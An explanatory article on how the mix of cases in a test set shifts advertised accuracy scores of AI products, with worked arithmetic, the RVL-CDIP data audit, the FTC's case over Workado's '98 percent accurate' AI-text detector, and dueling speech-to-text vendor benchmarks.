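# Homogeneous and heterogeneous test data in commercial AI comparisons

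## What the test mix is and how it sets the score

Companies that sell AI products usually advertise them with a score. A maker of software that detects machine-written text may print "98 percent accurate" on its home page, and a speech-to-text company may print its error rate beside those of its rivals. Each company gets its score by running the product on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of cases that the product gets right.

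Companies often choose their own test sets, which differ greatly in variety. A homogeneous test set contains data from one source, population or recording condition, such as audiobooks read by professionals. A heterogeneous test set spans several sources, populations, conditions or levels of difficulty, and might combine those audiobooks with phone calls, meetings and speakers with strong accents. Most products make fewer mistakes on clean, familiar data, so the company with the narrower test usually reports the higher score, though varied data can also raise a score, as it does for some medical models. A buyer who ranks products by their reported scores may therefore rank them wrongly, even if every company has calculated its score correctly.

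Medical testing has the same problem. In 1978 the clinical researchers Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misstate how a diagnostic test will perform in practice. Many writers still call this "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses "effect" instead, on the ground that a test's performance naturally varies from one group of patients to another.

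### The score as a weighted average

A stratum is one kind of case within a test set, such as accented speech or academic prose. The test mix is the share of the test set that each stratum makes up. If stratum k makes up a share wₖ of the test, and the product gets a share aₖ of that stratum right, then the overall accuracy S is

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

with one term per stratum and shares that add up to 1. This is plain arithmetic and holds for any accuracy score. The product determines the a's. Whoever assembled the test determines the w's.

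Take two invented vendors and two strata, easy cases and hard ones.

| | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Vendor's own test mix | Printed score | Score on half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 98 | 60 | easy only | 98 | 79 |
| Vendor B | 96 | 80 | half easy, half hard | 88 | 88 |

On the printed scores, A leads B by ten points, 98 to 88. On B's mix, A scores 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79 and trails by nine. Leaving out the hard cases adds 19 points to A's score (98 − 79), which turns a nine-point deficit into a ten-point lead.

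The better product for a buyer depends on the buyer's own mix of cases. If a share h of those cases is hard, A scores 98 − 38h and B scores 96 − 16h. The scores are equal when h is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. A does better below that share, by at most two points, and B does better above it, by up to 20 points if every case is hard.

Neither printed score lets the buyer work this out. A's test included no hard cases, so its 98 is consistent with any accuracy on them from 0 to 100, and A's score on B's mix could be anywhere from 49 to 99. B's test included both strata, but its 88 could come from accuracies of 88 and 88 or 100 and 76, as well as from the actual 96 and 80. Separate scores for each stratum would solve the problem by letting the buyer apply their own weights.

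The winner of a real comparison can also depend on the mix. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares search methods that fetch ready-made "skills" for AI agents, using 1,235 queries of three types, 774 of which are "source-role" queries. The researchers scored the same predictions with different weights on the query types. When they gave source-role queries no weight and scored the methods on another type, the winner was reciprocal rank fusion, a method that merges several ranked lists. When source-role queries had half the weight or more, a reranking model called BGE won.

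A language-model benchmark's name does not reveal its mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, but only 25.5 percent of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76.1 percent science and technology, so part of any gap between a model's English and Korean scores may come from the change of subjects. The researchers also ran 15 models on test sets of 1,000 questions, drawn 100 times under each of four mixes. Depending on the mix, a model's accuracy moved by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and by as much as 7.3.

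Shifts of that size matter much more when competing models have similar scores. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, draws on five sources and reports results recomputed with each source removed in turn. Individual scores moved by up to 13.5 points, but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same. GPT-5-mini's rank changed the most, falling from third to eighth when one source taken from Reddit was removed.

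### Whose weights

Combining several datasets into one test set means choosing how to weight them, even if the makers don't think of it as a choice. If they pool all the cases, each dataset counts in proportion to its size. A macro-average is the mean of the per-dataset scores, so each dataset counts equally. Suppose vendors A and B take a test with 9,000 easy cases in one dataset and 1,000 hard ones in another. With pooling, A scores 94.2 and B scores 94.4, which is practically a tie. With a macro-average, A scores 79 and B scores 88.

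Neither average is correct in general. A pooled score weights each dataset by its size, which depends on what happened to be collected, while a macro-average weights all datasets as if they were equally common. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, tried both. Weighting by size narrowed its confidence intervals by 56 to 68 percent and, in question answering, cut the top tier from 16 models to 4. *MÖVE* still uses equal weights, because its own small, domain-specific datasets would otherwise have had almost no effect on the score beside older public ones, which the models might have seen in training. Equal weights make the scores less precise but keep the test closer to the work the benchmark is meant to cover.

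Another option is to report two averages. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) does this for methods that save computation in image-reading models by discarding part of the input. One average gives the easy, medium and hard groups of examples equal weight, and the other keeps each dataset's existing mix. If the two averages differ, difficulty is affecting the result.

### Same cases or different cases

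In a head-to-head comparison, testers run two or more products on the same cases and score them the same way. In a cross-study comparison, somebody compares scores that different products earned on different test sets. Comparing A's 98 with B's 88 is a cross-study comparison, so the apparent difference between the products includes the 19 points that come from the mix.

*Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* (Leeflang and Reitsma, 2018) describes the same fault in medical research. If one group of patients took test A and a different group took test B, nobody can tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the tests or from the patients. Such evidence is still the norm. In November 2017 the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine, held 88 reviews of diagnostic accuracy, 52 of which compared tests. More than two thirds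 of the studies behind those reviews had examined only one of the tests.

Testing every product on the same cases removes the difference in mix, but someone still has to choose the mix. In a head-to-head comparison on easy cases alone, A would win 98 to 96, and the comparison would be fair to both vendors. Leeflang and Reitsma raise a similar concern about their preferred design, which is that patients who receive two tests may be unusual because their doctors could not reach a diagnosis with one.

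Test data also differ in how they relate to the training data. Internal validation tests the product on data from the same source as the training data, typically a portion that the developers set aside. External validation uses data from a new source. This distinction is separate from variety, since a test set can span many conditions and still be internal if the training data spanned the same ones. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that even a good external result proves little, because testing at one new hospital in one period shows only how the model performed there at that time. They want developers to test in many places and report how much the results vary.

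A score can be ambiguous about what it measures. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A company that reports a score of 98 has usually measured benchmark accuracy, but the buyer wants to know the accuracy across a wider population that includes the buyer's own data.

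### Many items, one source

A large test set looks like an answer to this, and vendors do like to mention how many cases they used. But the number of cases fixes only one of two sources of error. Suppose that a product's accuracy differs from source to source (from one hospital, newspaper or call centre to the next), and that a tester draws K sources at random and n cases in all, spread evenly over them. The variance of the score, taken as an estimate for sources in general, is

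(between-source variance) / K + (within-source variance) / n

Suppose a product is right about 90 percent of the time, so that a single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of 30 points, and its accuracy varies between sources with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 10,000 cases, variation within sources adds 900 / 10,000 = 0.09 to the variance of the score. If all the cases come from one source, variation between sources adds 8² = 64, and the typical error is the square root of 64.09, about 8 points. With sixteen sources, variation between sources adds only 64 / 16 = 4, and the typical error falls to about 2 points. More cases barely help in either situation. A test of 160 cases, ten from each of sixteen sources, has a typical error of 3.1 points, well below the 8 points for 10,000 cases from one source.

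The vendor with one source will not notice any of this, because the standard margin of error is calculated as if all 10,000 cases were independent and comes out well under one point.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Qiu had a small language model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems with the same difficulty mix, varying only the number of templates the problems came from.

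| Templates in the test | Variants of each | Spread of the score (standard deviation, points) | How often the usual 95 percent interval held the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

About three quarters of the variation in the model's success lay between templates. A model that can solve one variant of a template can usually solve the next, so further variants add little information. Survey statisticians express this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. This is another form of the formula above. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so a hundred problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

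How much this matters depends on the sources. Qiu ran the same exercise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and found that only 3.4 percent of the variance lay between repositories for a typical system. Drawing all 40 tasks from two repositories raised the spread from 7.1 points to 9.0, so they gave only as much information as about 26 more widely drawn tasks. This loss is much smaller than the one on the mathematics templates.

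Clusters in the data do not always reflect sources. Qiu grouped the problems in a third benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty level because it has no source labels, and found that the design-effect formula fitted well. But holding the mix of subjects and levels constant made the extra spread disappear. The spread had come from the test mix changing from draw to draw, which the formula cannot distinguish from a source effect. The remedy is to hold the mix constant before counting the sources.

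When test data comes from several sources, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error as scores within a group become more correlated. If scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. The method needs several groups. When Qiu tried a related technique, resampling whole repositories, on 40 tasks from a single repository, the resulting interval never contained the true score. Data from one source can't show how much sources differ, so the tester has to get that information elsewhere.

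### A narrow benchmark and its other defects

RVL-CDIP is a real test set that is narrow in this way. It has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume, and has been the standard benchmark for software that sorts documents by type since 2015. All of its pages come from an archive that American tobacco companies had to make public through litigation. They concern one industry, nearly all are scans of paper, and all predate 2006. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) surveyed 34 papers that report results on it and found that 23 use no other test set for document classification. The best reported accuracy is 98.8 percent.

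That number has other defects besides narrowness, and Larson and Leach's audit is useful because they measured them separately. Seven annotators spent about two years checking every page and found that about 10.5 percent of the labels are wrong or ambiguous, or belong to pages that fit no category. The rate is 1.5 percent for resumes and 31 percent for letters. A system that scores 98.8 percent against such labels must be reproducing most of the mistakes. Larson and Leach also found that 35.2 percent of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, often the same printed form with different entries.

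These two defects push the score in opposite directions. When Larson and Leach dropped the test pages with wrong or doubtful labels, models trained on the collection scored 2.3 to 4.1 points higher. When they dropped the duplicated pages instead, the same models scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. The remaining pages were no harder, since the scores of image models that had never trained on the collection changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. The trained models had been getting part of their score from pages they had, in effect, already seen.

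A third defect is that lawyers' identification codes appear on 92 percent of the pages. A classifier given only features of these codes labels 69 percent of the pages correctly. With the labels corrected and the codes and duplicates removed, the 13 models that Larson and Leach retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before, so the defects seem minor if one looks only at the overall score.

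These repairs don't make the collection less narrow. To test for narrowness, the auditors used 1,002 newer pages from government records and the web, most of which were never on paper. The table compares accuracy on the original test pages and the newer ones, first for models trained on the original labels and then for the same models trained and tested on corrected labels.

| Model | Original labels: tobacco pages | Original labels: newer pages | Corrected labels: tobacco pages | Corrected labels: newer pages |
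|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image only) | 89.3 | 61.4 | 92.8 | 73.1 |
| DiT (image only) | 92.8 | 71.2 | 95.9 | 86.9 |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (never trained on RVL-CDIP) | 54.0 | 93.1 | 58.7 | 93.1 |

The seven image-only models lost 21.6 to 27.9 points on the newer pages. Label errors account for a good part of that loss, since the gap shrank to between 9.0 and 19.7 points once the models had trained on corrected labels. The remaining gap is a better estimate of how much narrow data lowered the image models' scores. LayoutLMv3, which also reads the words, had almost no gap left after the same correction.

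SigLIP 2, a general-purpose model that matches images to short descriptions, moved in the opposite direction. It was far behind DiT on the tobacco pages and well ahead of it on the newer ones. Part of its rise comes from how the auditors built the new set. They admitted only unambiguous pages and found enough examples for just 12 of the 16 categories, so the new pages are probably easier. This makes the image models' losses more striking, but the two columns also differ in more than their source.

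The two test sets also differ in their mix of pages. Handwritten pages make up 6 percent of the original test set and 17.6 percent of the new one. LayoutLMv3 got only 16 to 31 percent of the new handwritten pages right when trained on the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93 percent when trained on corrected labels. Weighted by the 17.6 percent share, that gain of 62 to 77 points adds 11 to 13.5 points to the overall score. The overall score rose 13.4 points, so most or all of the improvement came from handwritten pages.

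## An AI-text detector sold as 98 percent accurate

The gap between scores on tobacco-company pages and scores on newer documents matters mostly to researchers. A US regulator brought a case against a company called Workado over a similar gap in its advertising.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, sells software for writing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector colours each sentence of a submitted text red, orange or green, depending on how machine-written it looks. Until June 2024 the company's website advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate, or in some places 98.3 percent. The detector was free up to a limit, and for about a year customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Workado of deceptive advertising. Workado settled without admitting or denying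 the allegations.

### Where the 98 came from

The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado took the model behind its detector from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and did not build or train it. The model was free. Students in Norway had made it, under the name RoBERTa-academic-detector, for an undergraduate thesis by giving RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, extra training on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

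On its website, Workado said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays and could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It marketed the detector mainly to advertisers, marketers and students. But the students who trained it had used no blogs, no Wikipedia entries and no AI writer except ChatGPT. The 98.3 percent figure came from their test on academic text, and Workado never tested the detector on the kind of text its customers submitted.

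The students also made broader models. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* lists twelve models, some trained on abstracts, some on introductions to Wikipedia articles and some on both. The academic RoBERTa model had an accuracy of 98.2 percent on abstracts, a tenth of a point below Workado's figure. The RoBERTa model trained on both kinds of text had an F1 score of 99.7 on Wikipedia but only 82.9 on abstracts. F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are right. The same model scored 99.3 on the mixed test, so a vendor could have truthfully advertised that score without telling buyers that the model did much worse on abstracts.

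### What 53 and 74.5 measure

The students also tested the academic model on non-academic text, but accounts of the results differ. The FTC said in its press release that the model was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, said the model identified 53.2 percent of the AI-generated text.

The complaint supports the watchdog's reading. According to the complaint, the model correctly identified 53.2 percent of non-academic AI-generated text. This is its sensitivity, the share of positive cases that a test catches. Its best accuracy on a non-academic mix of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also applies the 53 percent only to AI-generated text.

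The two figures together also give a rough specificity, the share of human texts that the model cleared.

| Test text | Accuracy | AI text caught | Human text cleared (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2 | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| Non-academic text | 74.5 | 53.2 | 95.8 |

The figures in the last column depend on each test being half human and half AI text. The students' other published figures for the abstracts are consistent with that split. The non-academic figure also depends on 74.5 and 53.2 coming from the same run. If they do, the model recognized human writing almost as reliably in non-academic text as in the abstracts, and nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from AI text that it misclassified as human.

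The model caught about half of the AI texts but, by this calculation, flagged only about 4 percent of the human ones, so it was far more informative than a coin, which would flag half of each. In the press release, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The claim in the complaint is narrower. It concerns a marketer who uses the detector only to find out whether AI-written copy would be recognised as such. Every text this customer submits is AI-written, so accuracy equals sensitivity, and the comparison with a coin is fair.

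The detector would seem more accurate to a teacher or editor who receives mostly human writing. Its calculated accuracy is 74.5 percent when half the texts are AI-written and 91.5 percent when one in ten is. The second figure isn't far from the 98 percent Workado advertised, but the detector would still miss almost half of the AI texts, and about four in ten of the texts it flagged would be human-written.

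The testing that the press release describes as independent was done by the students who had built the model, though they were independent of Workado. The only non-academic data on their model page are Wikipedia introductions, with GPT-3 as the AI writer, so the 74.5 and 53.2 figures probably come from those. If so, the "general-purpose" test was homogeneous, and none of the figures covers marketing copy.

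Losses like this are common among detectors trained on a single collection. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) trained detectors on two research benchmarks. They came close to the best published scores on those benchmarks but failed on other kinds of text and on text from other AI models. The detectors relied on markedly different features for each benchmark, which suggests they had learned the style of each collection instead of stable signs of machine authorship.

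### The evidence rule and what it leaves out

US law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC counts a performance claim as deceptive if the company lacks adequate evidence for it when it makes the claim. The FTC therefore only had to allege that Workado had no proper basis for the 98 percent figure when it advertised it, and did not have to establish how accurate the detector was on marketing copy.

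The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, applies this rule to any Workado product that claims to detect AI-generated content, including images. Workado may not advertise such a product's effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests or research done objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must be good enough and recent enough each time Workado repeats the claim, so an old test may no longer be enough as new AI writing tools appear.

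Workado must also keep its test data and records of where the data came from, how they differ from the training data and how it kept the two from overlapping. It must also record why the test data suit the product's expected uses, "including why the data distribution is appropriate", which comes close to making the company justify its test mix. Workado paid nothing, but it had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must report on its compliance. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

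Buyers may not see any of these records. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order described a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one by name. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, asked the FTC to require independent testing before Workado made any more claims about its AI. The FTC declined, saying that evidence can include independent tests and that the order was already adequate.

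The rule also does not set a minimum accuracy, specify a common test set, or require separate scores for each type of text. Two vendors could both comply and still publish scores that buyers can't compare. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance evidence were still developing and would probably require information about both training and testing.

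The FTC had already challenged claims about variety in December 2024, when it accused IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images came from about 100,000 people, and IntelliVision had generated variants of them. Variants of one face, like variants of one mathematics problem, add little new information. IntelliVision's claim of equal performance across groups also required separate scores for each group, rather than a single number like Workado's.

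### How commercial detectors do on varied writing

Workado's failure is weak evidence about the leading commercial detectors, which have done much better in independent tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human-written passages of six kinds and on matching passages from four AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions on 495 passages by 99 authors, all published before 2022. The table shows the percentage of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged.

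| Test | Human writing | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Amazon reviews | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| | Blogs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | News | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| | Novels | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | Restaurant reviews | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| | Résumés | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Epoch AI | Blogs | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| | Fiction | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| | Scientific papers | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The detectors missed little undisguised AI text. In the worst combination of genre and AI model in Jabarian and Imas's main test, Pangram missed 2 percent, Originality.ai under 5 and GPTZero 7, mostly on short reviews. In Epoch AI's test with plain prompts, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 AI passages. When the AI imitated a particular author's style, the three missed between 10 and 18 percent. Jabarian and Imas also found that an open-source RoBERTa detector, trained on text from the early language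 model GPT-2, wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages as AI, depending on the genre.

The rates in the test that included novels are best cases, because the researchers chose each detector's cut-off score separately for each genre, using the same passages they then scored. That doesn't explain why Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of novels in that test and 9.7 percent of fiction in the other. Its cut-off for novels was only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher cut-off could not have produced more false alarms. The difference more likely comes from changes to the product or from the writing, which was novels from before 2000 in one test and published short fiction in the other.

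A detector that makes no errors on n independent cases could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, or 0.6 percent for 495 passages. But each author contributed five passages, and if those five behave like a single observation, n is 99 and the limit is 3 percent.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used more varied material in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, drawing on 24 public datasets that included peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1 caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram. The team left non-English writing and texts of doubtful origin out of the human set, so the result doesn't cover them.

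Their results also include a misleading average. Some of the texts started from a person's ideas, but an AI wrote or polished the prose. The researchers count this stratum as AI-written, but they did not score Pangram on it because Pangram disregards light editing. In a sample of 860 documents, Pangram averages 97.5 percent and ProseLens, a research detector, averages 85.4. ProseLens's average includes the AI-polished texts, on which it scored 48.2. Averaged over the same three strata as Pangram, it scores 97.8. A note under the results explains the omission, but readers who compare only the averages will see a twelve-point gap between detectors that are nearly tied on the strata they share.

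Such disagreement over definitions is widespread. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) found in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that test datasets use different, often unstated definitions of AI text, so findings from one dataset do not carry over to another.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts, the only kind of text Workado's model was trained on. Neither detector flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When a language model wrote new abstracts for the same papers, Pangram missed 2.6 percent and GPTZero missed 15.7 percent. When the model only refined the original abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4 percent and GPTZero flagged 37.6 percent. Those flags are correct if any AI rewriting counts as AI text, but they are false alarms if only text written entirely by AI counts.

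Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1 percent in chemistry, 9.6 percent in computer science, 24.1 percent in political science and 26.6 percent in theology. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.1 to 15.2 percent across the same fields. Some of these authors may have used AI, and nobody knows how many. Karr and colleagues stress that the detectors behave unevenly across fields. But neither detector flagged any older abstracts in these fields, so real AI use is the more likely explanation for much of the difference.

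The score also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for both products on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, if only the label "AI" counts. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. A vendor and a school can therefore get quite different error rates from the same detector on the same essays.

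*Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), from FICS Research, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, calls the commercial tools too unreliable for judging academic misconduct, partly because people can get around them.

Good detectors can disagree even when nobody tries to fool them. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without error. But *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which used an older version of Pangram, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human, counting "mixed" as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI while GPTZero labelled them as human. Pangram had flagged half of the sample, so the two would disagree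 less often on a newspaper with few flagged articles. Nobody knows who wrote the disputed articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

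## Speech-to-text companies that each lead their own comparison

Companies that sell speech-to-text software publish far more test data than Workado did. Gladia's *Speech-to-Text Benchmark Results*, with data from March 2026, and AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded speech recognition, measured against the field* (2026), from November, both give results on each dataset for the company's own product and its rivals' products. Each company came first in its own comparison.

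The arithmetic on both pages is correct. The two companies chose different recordings and different ways of combining the results, and each tested an older version of the other's product.

### How testers count wrong words

The usual score is word error rate, or WER. A tester lines up the software's transcript with a reference transcript, normally one that a person has written or corrected, and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. The edits are of three kinds: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). If the reference has N words,

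WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says "please call me back before nine on Friday" and the software writes "please call back before five on a Friday", it has dropped "me", replaced "nine" with "five" and added "a". That is three errors in eight spoken words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. A lower WER is better. Because inserted words count as errors, WER can exceed 100 percent.

Word error rate (WER) counts all errors equally, so a stray "a" counts as much as a wrong hour. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a WER of 9 percent on an eleven-sentence message could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect transcript.

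Testers also have to decide what counts as a difference. Most first run both transcripts through a normaliser, a program that lowercases the text, removes punctuation and writes "seven" and "7" the same way. Many use the one OpenAI released with its Whisper speech model, or a modified version of it. Testers must also decide whether the reference should keep every "um" and false start (a verbatim reference) or leave them out (a clean one).

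The second decision can change a product's score greatly. Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation company, had one person read 106 English messages aloud and used the written script as the reference. With its default settings, ElevenLabs' live transcription model had a WER of 12.8 percent on the messages read in a quiet room, ranking ninth of eleven systems. It was writing down the reader's stumbles and repetitions, and with a setting that leaves those out, it scored 5.1 percent. Gladia and AssemblyAI both tested their rivals at default settings, so any mismatch between a product's default style and the references counts against that product.

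Error rates also depend on the kind of speech tested. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best systems average a WER of about 4.4 percent on a leading public benchmark, with about 2 percent on read speech and between 5 and 12 percent on spontaneous speech. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom's and OpenAI's live systems were practically tied on one reader's quiet English, at 7.4 and 7.3 percent. When the reader whispered, OpenAI's WER rose only to 8.8 percent, but Zoom's rose to 34.7 percent because it omitted more than a quarter of the words. Since this test used only one reader, the researchers repeated it with recordings of 107 other people. Zoom, two AssemblyAI models and one open model omitted between 7 and 31 percent of the whispered words, while six other systems omitted under 2 percent.

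### Gladia's average and its telephone calls

Gladia's headline figure is a macro-average over the four datasets on which it had results for all six companies in the summary. Switchboard consists of telephone conversations, Common Voice of volunteers reading sentences in several languages, VoxPopuli of speeches in the European Parliament, and Earnings22 of companies' earnings calls with investors. The last column is the mean of the three datasets other than Switchboard.

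| Product | Switchboard | Common Voice | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 | Mean of four | Mean without Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia Solaria-3 | 33.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| AssemblyAI | 42.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| Speechmatics | 46.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Voxtral | 48.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 55.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 17.1 | 4.4 |
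| Deepgram Nova-3 | 49.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 7.7 |

Solaria-3's four scores add up to 50.1 and AssemblyAI's to 55.2, for means of 12.5 and 13.8. Solaria-3 is ahead by 8.4 points on Switchboard but behind by a total of 3.3 on the other three datasets, because its small lead on Earnings22 is less than its combined deficit on Common Voice and VoxPopuli. Without Switchboard, AssemblyAI leads with a mean of 4.3, ElevenLabs moves from fifth to second, and Solaria-3 is fifth with 5.4.

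The four datasets have equal weight, but the products' scores span 21.3 points on Switchboard and at most 5.6 on any other dataset, so Switchboard mostly determines the ranking. If Switchboard has weight s, Solaria-3 scores 33.9s + 5.4(1 − s) and AssemblyAI scores 42.3s + 4.3(1 − s), which are equal when s is about 12 percent. Gladia's average gives Switchboard 25 percent, roughly twice the weight Solaria-3 needs to beat AssemblyAI.

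For a buyer whose recordings are mostly difficult phone conversations, Gladia's headline is the better guide of the two. Its Switchboard error rates of 34 to 55 percent are oddly high, though. In a companion report on live transcription, AssemblyAI ran 30 systems on CALLHOME, a collection of unscripted phone calls between friends and relatives, and their WER ranged from 8.4 to 23.3 percent. The gap suggests that hard speech isn't the only cause of the Switchboard errors. Other causes may be how Gladia cut the recordings or the style of the reference transcripts. AssemblyAI also scored each speaker's side of a CALLHOME call separately, which avoids the problem of overlapping speech.

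Gladia disclosed all of this. The summary at the top of its page gives the figures without Switchboard, including Solaria-3's fifth place, and the answer to its own question about which product has the lowest WER begins "It depends on the audio." Its rule for choosing the four datasets was also even-handed in effect. It excluded recordings from Gladia's own customers, where Solaria-3 led AssemblyAI by 0.4 points, and audiobooks in several languages, where Solaria-3 came last with 8.0 percent against AssemblyAI's 4.7. With both added, Solaria-3 would still lead AssemblyAI, by about 0.4 points instead of 1.3.

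### AssemblyAI's ranks and its noisy recordings

AssemblyAI combines its results differently, by averaging ranks. It ranked 15 systems, including its own new model and the previous one, on each of eight kinds of test. Three are ordinary WER tests on English, one with clean references, one with verbatim references and one with accented speakers. Of the other five, one covers names and numbers, two measure whether the software attributes words to the right speaker, one uses recordings that switch between languages, and one covers nine languages other than English. AssemblyAI's new model, AssemblyAI-STT-3.7, has the best mean rank, 2.1, followed by its previous model with 2.5 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2 with 4.1. Gladia's Solaria-1 is twelfth, with 10.3.

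One of Solaria-1's worst results is on a set of recordings with heavy background noise. Here is how much that set adds to some systems' mean WER across the ten datasets with clean references.

| System | Mean of ten datasets | Noisy recordings | Mean of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro (previous) | 5.0 | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.0 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
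| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 5.6 |
| AWS Transcribe | 7.4 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| Gladia Solaria-1 | 9.5 | 40.0 | 6.1 |

Solaria-1's scores on the ten datasets average 9.5. Without the noisy recordings, where it scored 40.0, its average falls to 6.1 and its gap with AssemblyAI's new model narrows from 4.3 points to 1.8.

Removing the noisy recordings would improve Solaria-1's mean error rate much more than its rank. On the clean-reference test it would rise from fourteenth to eleventh. On the verbatim test, where it made 38.6 percent errors on noisy speech, its mean error rate would fall from 12.3 to 10.6 percent, but it would stay eleventh of the 12 systems with complete results. Removing the noisy recordings from both tests would bring its mean rank from 10.3 to about 9.9, still near the bottom, because it also ranks low on accented speech and makes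 50.4 percent errors on recordings that switch languages. A buyer who only transcribes English calls can ignore the language-switching result, but it counts as much toward the mean rank as any of the English tests.

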